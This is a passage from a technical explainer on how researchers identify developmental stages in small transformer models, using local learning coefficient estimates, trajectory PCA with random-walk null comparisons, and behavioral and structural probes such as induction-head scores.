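For the language model, γ/(2*nβ*) is about 2.3. A direction with *c* = 23 contributes 0.45, close to the correct value, but a direction with *c* = 0.23 contributes only 0.05. The estimated LLC can therefore rise just because directions that already contributed to it have become steeper. For the regression model, γ/(2*nβ*) is about 0.1, so the same distortion affects only much flatter directions.

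The true local learning coefficient (LLC) is unknown for both models, so the estimates can't be checked against it. Hoogland and colleagues note that Lau and co-authors recovered the correct coefficient in cases where they knew it. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, say they cannot guarantee that their transformer estimates are accurate, but they have reason to believe that an attention head with a higher estimate than another also has a higher true LLC.

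If the same is true of checkpoints, it supports boundaries at peaks more than boundaries where the curve only slows down. Any distortion that preserves order also preserves peaks, but it might hide a slowdown, and it can make a steady climb look like a pause.

### From estimates to boundaries

The team fits a smooth curve to the noisy LLC estimates using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes nearby points have similar values. They then calculate the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step.

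Without smoothing, the slope would be too noisy to use late in training. If checkpoints are 100 steps apart and one estimate is wrong by 1, the error changes the slope by about 10 near step 1,000, where the next checkpoint is 0.095 away on the logarithmic scale. Near step 40,000, where the distance is 0.0025, the same error changes the slope by about 400. For comparison, the language model's average slope during LM4 is about 12.

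The next step is to find points where the slope is zero. This is straightforward at a peak or trough because the slope changes sign. At a shoulder, where a climb slows and then resumes, the slope may never reach zero, so the team accepts any slope whose absolute value is below a set tolerance. Many neighboring checkpoints can pass this test, so the team also requires the absolute slope to be at a local minimum.

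For the invented score from the first section, the slope against log time reaches about 15 in the first climb and 45 in the second, with a minimum of 0.59 in between. There is no boundary between the climbs at a tolerance of 0.5. At a tolerance of 1, every checkpoint from about step 5,370 to step 6,510 qualifies, which is 12 checkpoints if they are 100 steps apart. The local-minimum rule keeps only the one at step 6,000.

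Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the choice of log time and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure runs automatically.

### The stages of the two models

Applied to the two example models, the procedure gives these stages:

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | LLC curve at the end of the stage |
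|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | shoulder |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | peak |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | trough |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | shoulder |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | end of training |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | shoulder |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | peak |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | shoulder |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | trough |
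| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | end of training |

The end of LR2 is a clear turning point. The LLC rises by 149 up to step 40,000 and then falls by 12.3 over the next 86,000 steps, so this boundary does not depend on the tolerance. Noise is also unlikely to have produced it. When the team repeated the regression estimates with different seeds, the standard deviation averaged 4.2 over training, about a third of the fall in LR3. The boundary is also visible in the loss curve. Its exact step is less certain, because the LLC curve is nearly flat around the peak and a small error can shift the highest point to an earlier or later step.

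The end of LM1 at step 900 is only a shoulder in the curve. The LLC rises by 26.4 before it and by 22.5 after it, so the slope could have stayed positive throughout. The step counts as a boundary because the rise slowed enough for the slope to fall within the tolerance. With a stricter tolerance or heavier smoothing, LM1 and LM2 might count as one stage.

A one-layer version of the language model complicates this boundary further. Its predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs at step 900, as in the two-layer model, but its LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, and step 900 was its second boundary instead of its first. The team did not investigate this fall closely. They used a larger step size and stronger localization for the one-layer model, so the sampler might be responsible for part of the difference. Either way, the same change in behavior can coincide with differently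 shaped features of the LLC curve.

LM3 has a turning point at each end, but it is the least certain of the first four language model stages. The local learning coefficient falls by 1.57 during LM3, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.07 in the average sampled loss. If this fall were an artifact, both turning points would disappear. Wang and colleagues found no LM3 in some other seeds.

The final stages also need caution. The estimate rises by 3.56 in LR5, less than the standard deviation between repeated estimates, although that comparison is strict because the curve uses the same noise at every checkpoint. LR5 also ends at the checkpoint where the choice of loss function affected the estimate. In the language model, the procedure can split LM5 into further stages, but Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from this because the late estimates are too noisy.

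### The refined LLC

An LLC curve for the whole model cannot show which part is changing. Wang and colleagues address this with the refined LLC, which restricts the estimator by weights, by data, or by both. The weight-refined LLC varies only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as code, even if the model was trained on something else.

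The calculation hardly changes. For a single head, the sampler discards the part of each update that would move any other weights. For code, it calculates both the gradients and the average loss on code. Wang and colleagues used four chains of 200 steps, with *nβ* = 30 and γ = 200. Each curve therefore takes 800 sampling steps per checkpoint, compared with 4,000 under the settings of Hoogland and colleagues, but the language model has 16 heads, so a full set of head curves takes 12,800.

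The heads' curves start out similar and gradually diverge. A clustering algorithm tended to group together the curves of heads with the same function. In the second layer, for example, it separated the two induction heads from the six heads that mainly predict memorized token sequences. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye, and each layer has only eight curves, so the match is suggestive rather than strong statistical evidence.

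These curves put boundaries at different steps for different parts. On code, the LLC of one induction head peaks several thousand steps after that of the other. To check whether this reflects a real delay, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with its average and tracked the model's in-context learning score. With the earlier head disabled, the score improved at about the time of the later head's peak. With the later head disabled, it improved at about the time of the earlier head's peak. When they sampled the weights of both heads together, the curve's turning point came at the end of the overall improvement in in-context learning. The whole-model curve shows a single stage, LM4, even though the two heads developed thousands of steps apart.

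Another experiment is relevant to the concern that opposite changes could cancel in the total. The team measured the heads' LLCs on predictions generated by a one-layer model, which has learned only fairly simple token sequences. During LM3, the estimates began to fall for the sequence-predicting heads in the first layer but rose for those in the second. The second-layer estimates did not start to fall until LM5. The researchers suggest that the first-layer heads were switching from predicting some simple sequences to helping the second layer predict more complex ones.

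So one part of the model can become simpler while another becomes more complex, at least on this artificial data. That does not prove that opposing changes cancelled out to produce either end of LM3. The LLCs of individual heads do not add up to the LLC of the whole model, because each estimate holds the other heads fixed.

Changing the data has less effect on the LLC curve for the whole model. Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC on general text, scientific abstracts, three human languages and three programming languages. Except for code, most of the curves looked like the original curve shifted up or down. The largest differences were in stage LM3, where the LLC fell at steps 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500 on some datasets and flattened out on others.

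The researchers attribute these shifts mainly to the sampler settings, in particular an increase in *nβ* from 23 to 30. Hoogland and colleagues list *nβ* as 21.7. The published settings also differ in localization, which doubled from 100 to 200, and in the number of chains, which fell from 20 to 4. Any of these differences could have contributed. If the explanation is broadly right, changing how we sample the same checkpoints can move a boundary by up to 1,000 steps or leave a stage with no clear fall.

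### LLC curves for larger models

The most extensive evidence from larger networks comes from Pythia, the open model family described in the first section. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated LLCs across the training checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the language model above. To check the estimates, the researchers measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount.

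The volume definition links the LLC to compression, because each time we halve the allowed error, specifying an acceptable parameter setting takes about λ more bits. Urdshals and colleagues make this precise with a two-part code, in which a sender transmits a description of a model and then the data encoded with that model's predictions. A finer description takes more bits but shortens the encoded data, and the best precision is about 1/*n* for *n* examples. They prove that there is a code whose total length exceeds the ideal by λ log *n* plus smaller terms, and λ log *n* is also the complexity term in the free energy formula. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly.

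In the experiments, models with higher estimated LLCs tended to be harder to compress. The match was closest for quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision. The number of bits needed was linear in the estimated LLC over a large fraction of the training steps. This is encouraging for the curve as a whole, because sampling errors alone would be unlikely to track compressibility so closely.

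The close linear fit is weaker support for individual boundaries. If the relationship were exactly linear, the two curves would pause at the same steps, but a close fit over a long climb can hide disagreements about a short pause or a dip as small as the one in LM3. The two measures are also not completely independent, because quantization and SGLD both perturb the weights and measure how much the loss rises, so both may overemphasize steep directions.

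Wang and colleagues applied the refined LLC to the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, comparing each head's estimate on code with its estimate on general text. In one layer, the head that attends to the previous token stood out, and in the next, the heads split into two groups by the end of training. A separate test of attention patterns confirmed that one group consisted of induction heads, with one exception. The refined LLC can therefore help find the parts of a circuit in a model about 20 times larger than the original. Because the experiment identified heads rather than stages, it doesn't show whether the pauses in a larger model's LLC curve are as easy to find.

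## Finding boundaries in the path of the model's outputs

The LLC describes the surroundings of a model's parameters. In the 2024 version of their study, Hoogland and colleagues also looked for boundaries in function space, where each checkpoint is a point given by its outputs. They plotted the path of these points during training and used its turns to corroborate the boundaries from the LLC curve. This method, trajectory PCA, takes little compute because it only requires running each checkpoint on the inputs, with no sampling. But random motion also produces turns, so a turn does not necessarily mark a boundary.

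### Drawing the path

Function space has too many dimensions to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. These directions are the principal components. A point's position along a component is its score, and a component's explained variance is its share of the total spread.

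Trajectory PCA applies this to checkpoints:

1. Run every checkpoint on the same inputs and join its outputs into one long vector.
2. Stack the vectors in a matrix, one for each checkpoint.
3. Apply PCA and keep the leading components. Hoogland and colleagues keep three, which account for 78 percent of the variance in each of their two models.
4. Smooth each component's scores over training by averaging every score with its neighbors. For the language model, the width of this average more than tripled between the start of training and step 30,000.
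5. Plot the smoothed scores against each other in pairs: the first component against the second, the first against the third, and the second against the third.

The technique comes from molecular dynamics, where researchers call it essential dynamics and use it to track how proteins move. Neuroscientists apply it to recordings of brain activity. Hoogland and colleagues credit Catherine Olsson and co-authors with first using it to study transformer development, in 2022. Olsson's team applied PCA to the models' losses on individual tokens instead of their full outputs, and found a sharp turn in the paths of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Hoogland and colleagues saw a rounded turn in the same place and attribute the sharpness to the small number of checkpoints in the earlier work.

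Hoogland and colleagues looked for places where the path of the model's outputs circles a point or turns sharply. If training moved from one critical point of the loss to the next, researchers could instead look for places where the path slows almost to a stop, since it would do so at each critical point. Hoogland and colleagues do not expect this in general. The loss of their language model has no clear plateaus, and they saw no point where the whole path stopped.

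### Circles, cusps and forms

The osculating circle at a point on a curve is the circle that fits the curve best there. It passes through the point in the same direction as the curve and bends by the same amount, so a tight turn has a small circle. As we move along the curve, the center of this circle usually moves too. At a vertex the center momentarily stops, and we move as if circling a fixed point.

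Hoogland and colleagues use the curve (*t*, 1 − *t*²) as an example. This is an arch with its top at (0, 1), and we can calculate the circle at any point:

| *t* | Point on the curve | Center of the circle | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.99) | (−0.004, 0.47) | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.75) | (−0.5, −0.25) | 1.41 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (−4, −2.5) | 5.59 |

Between *t* = 0 and *t* = 0.1, the center moves by only 0.03. Between *t* = 1 and *t* = 1.1, it moves by almost 1.5. The top of the arch is therefore a vertex. We can also see this from the squared distance between the curve and the point (0, 0.5), which is

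*t*² + (½ − *t*²)² = ¼ + *t*⁴

The *t*² terms cancel, so the distance barely changes near the top. At *t* = 0.3 it is still only 0.508, compared with 0.5 at the top. (A later line in the paper misprints the center as (0, 1), which is a point on the curve.)

To find vertices in real data, the team plots the centers of all the circles. These centers trace a second curve, the evolute, which has a sharp point wherever the original curve has a vertex.

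A cusp is a sharp point in the path, like a vertex whose circle has radius zero. Formally, the first two derivatives of both coordinates must be zero at a cusp, but in practice the team looks for abrupt changes in direction.

A form is a point in function space that, at the same training step, lies either at a cusp or at the center of a vertex's circle in each of the three plots. At the end of LR2, for example, the regression model's path has a cusp in the plot of the first component against the second and a vertex in each of the other two. Hoogland and colleagues attach no meaning to a feature that appears in only one plot, because the smoothing might have created it.

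### How a shortcut could produce a form

To explain why a path might circle a point, Hoogland and colleagues describe a model that finds a shortcut for part of its data. A shortcut here is a function that gives fairly good but imperfect answers on some inputs, and that the model can learn quickly. If the loss is the squared error, its gradient has three parts:

- a pull toward the shortcut, on the inputs where it applies
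- a pull toward the correct answers, on all the other inputs
- a correction for the difference between the shortcut and the correct answers, which the team assumes to be small

If the first pull acts much faster than the second, the model soon gets about as close to the shortcut as it can. It then slowly improves on the other inputs, while its path on the inputs where the shortcut applies keeps moving at an almost constant distance from the shortcut. The path therefore appears to circle the shortcut, which is the form.

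The loss keeps falling because the model is still improving on the other inputs, so a stage can end without a plateau in the loss. This is the function-space version of the team's idea about the LLC, that parts of a model may have settled on parts of the data while the rest is still learning.

The explanation assumes much of what it would need to show. Near a minimum, a quantity usually changes with the square of the time from that point, but a form requires the much flatter fourth-power behavior of the arch, which the team simply adds as a condition. The explanation therefore shows that forms are possible but gives no reason to expect one whenever a model exhausts a shortcut.

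### Forms compared with LLC boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues count a form near the end of a stage as further evidence for the boundary there, but they don't specify how near it has to be. They found two forms in the language model and four in the regression model. The last column gives the steps during which the path appears to circle each form.

| Form | Step | Nearest LLC boundary | Difference | Range of influence |
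|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 7,000 | 6,500 (end of LM2) | +500 | 6,500–10,000 |
| Language 2 | 17,700 | 17,000 (end of LM4) | +700 | 17,500–25,000 |
| Regression 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 (end of LR1) | +1,500 | 1,800–2,600 |
| Regression 2 | 34,500 | 40,000 (end of LR2) | −5,500 | 30,000–40,000 |
| Regression 3 | 106,100 | 126,000 (end of LR3) | −19,900 | 90,000–125,000 |
| Regression 4 | 168,900 | no match | – | 150,000–190,000 |

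The agreement is good for the language model. The differences of 500 and 700 steps are smaller than the shifts of up to 1,000 steps that Wang and colleagues saw when they repeated the LLC estimates with different data and sampler settings.

This evidence is weaker for the regression model. The first form occurs at two and a half times the step count of the boundary it is supposed to support, and its range of influence does not include that boundary. The second is 5,500 steps before its boundary, only slightly more than the widest spacing between the LLC estimates. The third is almost 20,000 steps early, about four times that spacing. The fourth is nearly 43,000 steps from the closest boundary, which the team had already paired with the third.

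The signs of the differences also vary. The first three forms in the table come after their boundaries and the next two come before theirs, so a constant delay between the two methods can't account for the differences.

The boundaries at the ends of LM1, LM3 and LR4 have no form. The LLC evidence for LM3 is also uncertain. The first language form's influence covers all of LM3 and continues beyond it, so the path shows one long turn where the LLC curve has a peak and then a trough.

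The team also uses the regression forms as evidence for extra stages, which appear when they loosen the tolerance for a flat LLC curve. They split LR2 into three parts, and LR3 and LR4 into two each, and list the form at step 34,500 as support for the last part of LR2. A form near step 40,000 supports a boundary there, but a form inside a stage is only evidence that something happened during that stage. Any form would fall inside one part or another, so this support is very weak.

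### What the two language forms encode

Like a checkpoint, a form is a vector of logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. Hoogland and colleagues could therefore study a form as if it were a model, and they looked at which positions in sample texts had the most extreme logits.

For the form at step 7,000, many of the high values were at positions where the next token began with a space, and so started a new word. Many of the low values were at positions where the next token continued the current word, as when "ruption" follows "cor". The team interprets this form as a rough rule in favor of short words. Alone, the rule would suppress many correct continuations, but the team suggests that other parts of the gradient were training the model to produce those continuations at the same time.

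The form's coordinates on the three components are 99, −5 and 14, so it lies almost entirely along the first component. The team notes that the first component has the same pattern of values as the form. We therefore learn from the interpretation what changed most over training as a whole, and much less about what happened near step 7,000.

For the form at step 17,700, the extreme values were concentrated at repeated pairs of tokens. In one example, "diving" appears twice in a passage about a trip to Brunei, with 32 tokens between occurrences. The form had a high value at the second occurrence, where a model with an induction circuit could copy the ending from the first. The most extreme low values were less informative, because the first five came from text in which both tokens were the symbol software displays for an unreadable character.

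This form has sizable coordinates on all three components, and its pattern differs from the second component's. It also fits the structural evidence, since the induction heads developed during LM4, which ends at step 17,000. But the model could already use repeated pairs by then and kept that ability afterward, so points later on the path might show the same pattern without being near a boundary.

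### Random walks also turn

A random walk has no stages, but its PCA projection is a smooth curve with a bend. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out the exact shape of this curve in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*.

Suppose that a point starts at zero and takes *n* independent random steps in a space with many more than *n* dimensions. We can break the sequence of steps down into waves, from slow to fast. In random noise, all of these waves are equally strong. A position is the sum of the steps so far, though, and in a sum the ups and downs of a fast wave largely cancel out, while those of a slow wave build up. A wave that completes *k* half-cycles over the whole walk ends up with a height proportional to 1/*k*. PCA picks out the waves in order of strength, so the score on component *k* at step *t* is proportional to

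(1/*k*) · cos(π*kt*/*n*)

The variance of each wave is proportional to the square of its height, 1/*k*². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, component *k* accounts for a share of 6/(π²*k*²). Here are the first three shares next to those of the two example models:

| | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
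| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% |

The language model's shares of variance are very close to those of a random walk. Since noise alone concentrates variance in a few components to nearly the same degree, we cannot treat this concentration as evidence of simple, stagelike development. This does not mean that the model's path is random, because training clearly moved it toward better predictions.

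The regression model departs further from the random walk. Its second component has about 1.6 times the variance of its third, compared with 2.25 times for the random walk. Steady drift in one direction does not explain the model's shares on its own either, although it could account for the large first share. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that in a long walk with constant drift, the first component picks up the drift and the others behave like a walk without it. The second component should then have about four times the variance of the third.

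Hoogland and colleagues use the 61 percent figure elsewhere in their study. When they applied PCA to the language model's vectors that encode each token's position in the text, the first component accounted for 94.2 percent of the variance at step 6,400. They took this as a sign that the vectors were more orderly than a random walk. They do not make the same comparison for the training path when they discuss the pitfalls of PCA.

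The shape of the random walk's path is a more direct problem for locating boundaries. The first two scores follow cos θ and cos 2θ, where θ goes from 0 to π during the walk. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, like the arch above, with its vertex exactly halfway through the walk. If we analyze only the first half of the walk, the vertex moves to what was the quarter point. The turn comes from where we chose to start and stop, not from any change in the walk at that step. Plotting other pairs of components gives more elaborate patterns called Lissajous curves.

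Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the prediction with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The result does not depend on the distribution of the steps, as long as they average zero, have finite variance and vary in far more directions than there are steps. Adding momentum to gradient descent, which carries part of each update over to the next, does not change the shares in the limit of a long walk.

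They also studied a real training run of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps. Over 1,500 steps from the middle of the run, the path strongly resembled a random walk, with some extra variance in the first component. This experiment used the model's parameters, so it is not direct evidence about paths in function space, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of points that moves in the same way. According to Carroll and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Shinn, *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis*, shows that more general smooth time series can produce distorted versions of the same waves. Hoogland and colleagues also cite this paper.

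### How much the forms add to a turn

Hoogland and colleagues call Lissajous curves the null hypothesis for trajectory PCA, and they accept that a turn does not by itself show that anything important happened at that step. They give several reasons to think that the forms are not just Lissajous curves.

They point out that their models' scores look like waves only in some stages of training, whereas those of a random walk do so throughout. This rules out the simplest random walk but not all random walks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein measured how quickly the steps shrank while they trained a linear model, then simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. The two paths looked very similar. A random walk can therefore lose its regular waves when its step size changes, as step size usually does during training.

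A better argument is that a form has to appear in all three plots at once. We can test this on the random walk at its midpoint. The plots of the first component against the second and of the second against the third both have a vertex there, and the centers of the two circles match, at zero on every component. In the plot of the first against the third, the path goes straight through that center without a cusp. So the random walk satisfies the definition in two of the three plots, and only the plot of the first against the third distinguishes it from a form. To use that plot, the team would have to tell a cusp from a smooth crossing in a smoothed curve.

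The team also derives conditions that the scores should meet at a form, the first being that each score should either equal the form's coordinate on that component or have zero slope. For the regression model, the scores whose slopes were not near zero were 45, 64 and 68, and the matching coordinates were 45, 61 and 63. For the language model, these scores were 109, −31 and 33, and the coordinates were 99, −21 and 33. The match is quite close, but it is weak evidence against the null because the random walk passes the same test perfectly at its midpoint. There the first and third scores are zero, like the coordinates of the center, and the second score is at a trough.

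The most useful check is the distance from each form over time, which Hoogland and colleagues calculate without smoothing. This curve should have a very flat bottom at a form, and they report that it does. The random walk fails this test because, near its midpoint, the squared distance from the matching center grows with the square of the elapsed time instead of the fourth power.

Even so, the definition of a form is too strict. If the path stays at a constant distance from a point in all three plots at once, each of its three coordinates must stay constant, so the path has to stop. The team says that the whole path never stops. Their forms can therefore satisfy the definition only approximately, and they do not say how large the error may be. Their appendix also gives a looser definition, in which the distance has to be flat in the three-dimensional space but not in each separate plot. This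 is too easy to satisfy, because every point on a corkscrew curve qualifies with a suitable choice of center.

The forms are therefore better evidence than a turn in one plot, but how much better depends on how often noise produces something that passes as a form. One could estimate this directly by applying the same smoothing and search to simulated random walks with shrinking steps. The team's comparison with a simulated random walk covers only the scores over time.

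Hoogland and colleagues dropped trajectory PCA from their method in the 2025 version of their study, and they do not explain the change where they describe it. In discussing related work, they cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying loss landscapes with dimensionality reduction, but they do not connect this with their own earlier results.

### Comparing many models in one plot

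Carroll and colleagues kept trajectory PCA and reduced its main weakness by putting many models in the same plot. They used it to study regression models with *M* fixed hidden vectors. These models can either use ridge regression or memorize the vectors.

They trained 24 models with different values of *M*, all from the same starting parameters. All the training sets shared one hidden vector, which let them test every model on the same 512 sequences, each with 16 examples. They represented each checkpoint as a vector of its 8,192 predictions. Stacking these vectors for all 2,203 checkpoints of each model gave a matrix with almost 53,000 rows. They ran a single PCA on this matrix, a method they call joint trajectory PCA, to plot all 24 paths on the same axes.

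The team also calculated what perfect ridge regression and perfect memorization would predict on these sequences, and marked both in the plot. They left these points out of the PCA, so the points did not influence the choice of axes. The second component still followed the difference between ridge regression and memorization. The first component followed the loss on the common hidden vector, which the team describes as a measure of how far training has progressed.

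With few hidden vectors, the paths went directly to memorization. As *M* rose toward 128, they bent further toward ridge regression before turning away. From *M* = 362 upward, they went to ridge regression and stayed there. The models with 182 and 256 vectors ended in between.

Carroll and colleagues repeat the warning that a turn may be meaningless, and say they trust these turns only because they match a separate measurement, the loss on new hidden vectors, which is lowest when a model is closest to a general solution. This loss reached its minimum at step 9,200 for *M* = 64 and step 14,700 for *M* = 128, and the second component's turning points coincided with these minima. Both measurements come from the same checkpoints, but they use different test problems, and the team took the step numbers from the loss instead of the plot.

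The comparison between models is also evidence against a random walk. Noise would bend all the paths in much the same way, but here the bend changes with *M* in the order the explanation predicts. This makes the case more convincing than the one for forms, where the team had a single path through function space and no landmarks known in advance. But the two components account for only 27.5 percent of the variance, so the plot leaves out most of the differences between checkpoints. Carroll and colleagues also knew the possible solutions in advance, which few researchers will.

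Carroll and colleagues also tested how the choice of checkpoints affects the result. Their full set combined checkpoints at every 100th step with others spaced logarithmically. The logarithmic checkpoints alone gave paths similar to those from the full set, but the evenly spaced ones gave fairly different paths. PCA weights every checkpoint equally, so adding checkpoints to one part of training gives that part more influence over the components. About 40 percent of the logarithmic checkpoints fall in the first 1,000 steps, compared with less than 1 percent of the evenly spaced ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that other kinds of change dominate when training time is on a linear scale. They also smoothed the evenly spaced paths much less, which may account for some of the difference. The number of test sequences mattered far less, and 16 gave roughly the same paths as 512.

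## Behavioral and structural probes

Carroll and colleagues trusted the turns in their plot because a separate measurement, the loss on new hidden vectors, turned at the same steps. That loss is a behavioral probe, meaning a score computed from a model's outputs. A structural probe is computed from a model's weights, its attention patterns or its response to ablation (disabling a part and measuring the effect). The LLC curve shows that something changed near a boundary. A probe can identify what changed because it targets one ability or component, but only if researchers thought to test for that change.

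### Behavioral probes

The bigram score measures how closely a model's predictions match the frequencies of token pairs. Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, which gives a share *q*(*t*′|*t*) for every pair. At a position where the current token is *t*, the score is

−Σ *q*(*t*′|*t*) log *p*(*t*′)

where *p* is the model's predicted probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The team averages this over 5,000 fixed positions. Lower is better, and a model gets the lowest possible score by predicting exactly the pair frequencies.

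Suppose B follows a certain token three quarters of the time and C follows it otherwise. A model that predicts these shares has a bigram score of 0.56, and one that gives B and C equal chances scores 0.69. A better model might use the earlier text to predict B with a probability of 0.99, but it would score 1.16, the worst of the three. The bigram score therefore falls while a model learns token pairs and rises once it relies on more context, and the minimum can serve as a landmark.

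The *n*-gram score covers longer sequences. To find common ones, the team took GPT-2's vocabulary, which its makers built by repeatedly merging frequent pairs, and split each entry into tokens from their own smaller vocabulary. "Python" becomes P/y/th/on, a sequence of four. They kept the first 1,000 sequences of each length *n* and calculated

(average loss at position *n* of ordinary text) / (average loss on the last token of the common sequences)

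A higher score means the model is better at common sequences than at ordinary text of the same length. The ratio is meant to cancel out general improvement, but it does so only if both losses fall by the same proportion. If both losses fall by 1, from 6 and 4 to 5 and 3, the score rises from 1.5 to 1.67.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define the in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify a text's language and type, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token context. If the loss falls equally at both positions, the score doesn't change. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues use two versions, one comparing the first and fourth inputs and the other the fourth and eighth. The hidden vector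 has four unknown coordinates, so the early examples mostly help locate it, and the later ones help average out the noise.

### Structural probes

The language model learns a vector, called a positional embedding, for each position in the text. To find out whether the model uses these vectors, the team set them all to zero and measured the test loss at 13 positions between 1 and 1,000. If the loss doesn't change, the model doesn't use them.

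The other structural probes for this model concern the induction circuit. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. In the sequence A B C A B, for example, the position of C then carries a record that B came before it. In the second layer, an induction head at the final B attends to the position with that record and raises the score of C as the next token. The induction head needs this record to work, so we would expect the previous-token head to form first.

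The previous-token score measures how much a head attends to the previous token, averaged over 10,000 sequences of random tokens so that the model cannot rely on familiar phrases. The prefix-matching score uses another 10,000 random sequences, in which a token A appears twice and a token B follows its first appearance. At the second A, an induction head should attend to B. The appendix by Hoogland and colleagues instead describes attention to the first A. This is probably a mistake, since they would otherwise have no reason to place B in the sequences. Under the printed definition, a head that only attends to earlier copies of the current token would score well.

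Identifying an induction head requires testing more than its attention. Olsson and colleagues also require that the head raise the score of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads passed the attention test but lowered that token's score.

Composition scores come directly from the weights. For two heads in different layers, the score is

‖*MW*‖ / (‖*M*‖ · ‖*W*‖)

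where *W* is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, *M* is the matrix with which the later head reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads from the directions in which the earlier one writes. For induction, the relevant version is K-composition, in which *M* is the later head's combined query and key matrix. Even unrelated heads don't score zero. In a model whose vectors have 256 coordinates, two randomly oriented matrices score about 1/√256, or 0.06, and the team's plots only go up to 0.20.

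For the regression model, the main structural probe is the size of the layer normalization weights. Layer normalization rescales a vector inside the model to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. When a weight reaches zero, the next component no longer receives that coordinate. The team calls this collapse and tracks the share of weights with a magnitude below 0.1. They also measure how concentrated each head's attention is, using a normalized entropy that is 1 when a head attends equally to all available positions and 0 when it attends to only one.

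### The language model's stages

| Stage | Change in outputs | Change inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 (to step 900) | predictions approach pair frequencies | – |
| LM2 (to 6,500) | common sequences of three and four tokens | positional embeddings start to matter; heads begin to compose |
| LM3 (to 8,500) | – | previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 (to 17,000) | in-context learning | induction heads form; previous-token heads develop further |
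| LM5 (to 50,000) | none found | none found |

The closest match is at the end of LM1. The bigram score reaches its minimum around step 900, only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. Setting the positional embeddings to zero makes almost no difference before this boundary but increases the loss after it. This order makes sense because pair frequencies depend only on the current token, while longer sequences require the model to know the order of the tokens. The one-layer model shows the same changes at the same checkpoint.

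During LM2, the scores for sequences of three and four tokens improve considerably. Near the start of this stage, the two heads that later become induction heads also begin to compose with first-layer heads, but their prefix-matching scores do not rise until LM4, more than 7,000 steps later. The start of the induction circuit can therefore reasonably be dated to LM2 from the weights, which show the heads becoming connected, or to LM4 from the attention patterns, which show them starting to work as a circuit. Composition also becomes more selective later, as the induction heads keep composing with the two previous-token heads while their composition scores with other first-layer heads fall.

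The previous-token scores of these two first-layer heads rise during both LM3 and LM4, so this probe supports the boundary at step 6,500 but not the one at 8,500. Some first-layer heads had already begun to attend more to the previous token in LM2. The evidence for the end of LM3 comes from the second layer, where prefix matching increases during LM4 as the in-context learning score falls. The probes don't explain why the LLC decreases in LM3, though the team suggests that interactions between heads may be responsible.

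In LM4, the model gets better at predicting later occurrences of "Dursley" in the opening of *Harry Potter* once the name has appeared. Olsson and colleagues found the same improvement in their models, but they also found that after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs". This specific decline is stronger evidence of copying than an overall improvement would be.

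LM5 covers two thirds of training, and the team found no significant change during it. The loss still fell by 0.34 in this stage, almost twice as much as in LM3, so the model was learning something that these probes don't measure. Wang and colleagues' head-level LLC estimates also changed during LM5.

### The regression model's stages

In LR1, the regression model learns to ignore the context and predict values close to zero, the best answer without examples. The probe is the mean squared prediction, which reaches a minimum of 0.1 slightly after the boundary at step 1,000, because the model can still be finishing one process when the next begins. Other models, trained on fixed sets of hidden vectors whose average is not exactly zero, came closer to the prediction based on that average than to zero. The stage is therefore better described as learning the average task, which happens to be zero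 in the main model.

In-context learning develops in LR2, mostly during the first half. When the model begins to improve on early inputs, it temporarily gets worse on later ones. The gain from the fourth input to the eighth stops growing around step 23,000, well before the LLC peaks at step 40,000, while the gain from the first to the fourth keeps growing throughout training. In-context learning explains what happened in LR2 but not why the stage ends where it does.

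The changes detected by the structural probes occur closer to that boundary. One of the five directions in which the model encodes its inputs and outputs starts to shrink in the second half of LR2, and the final normalization weights start to collapse toward its end. Several attention heads also learn to attend to fixed positions regardless of content. The team reports that the stages line up closely with changes in the heads' attention entropy.

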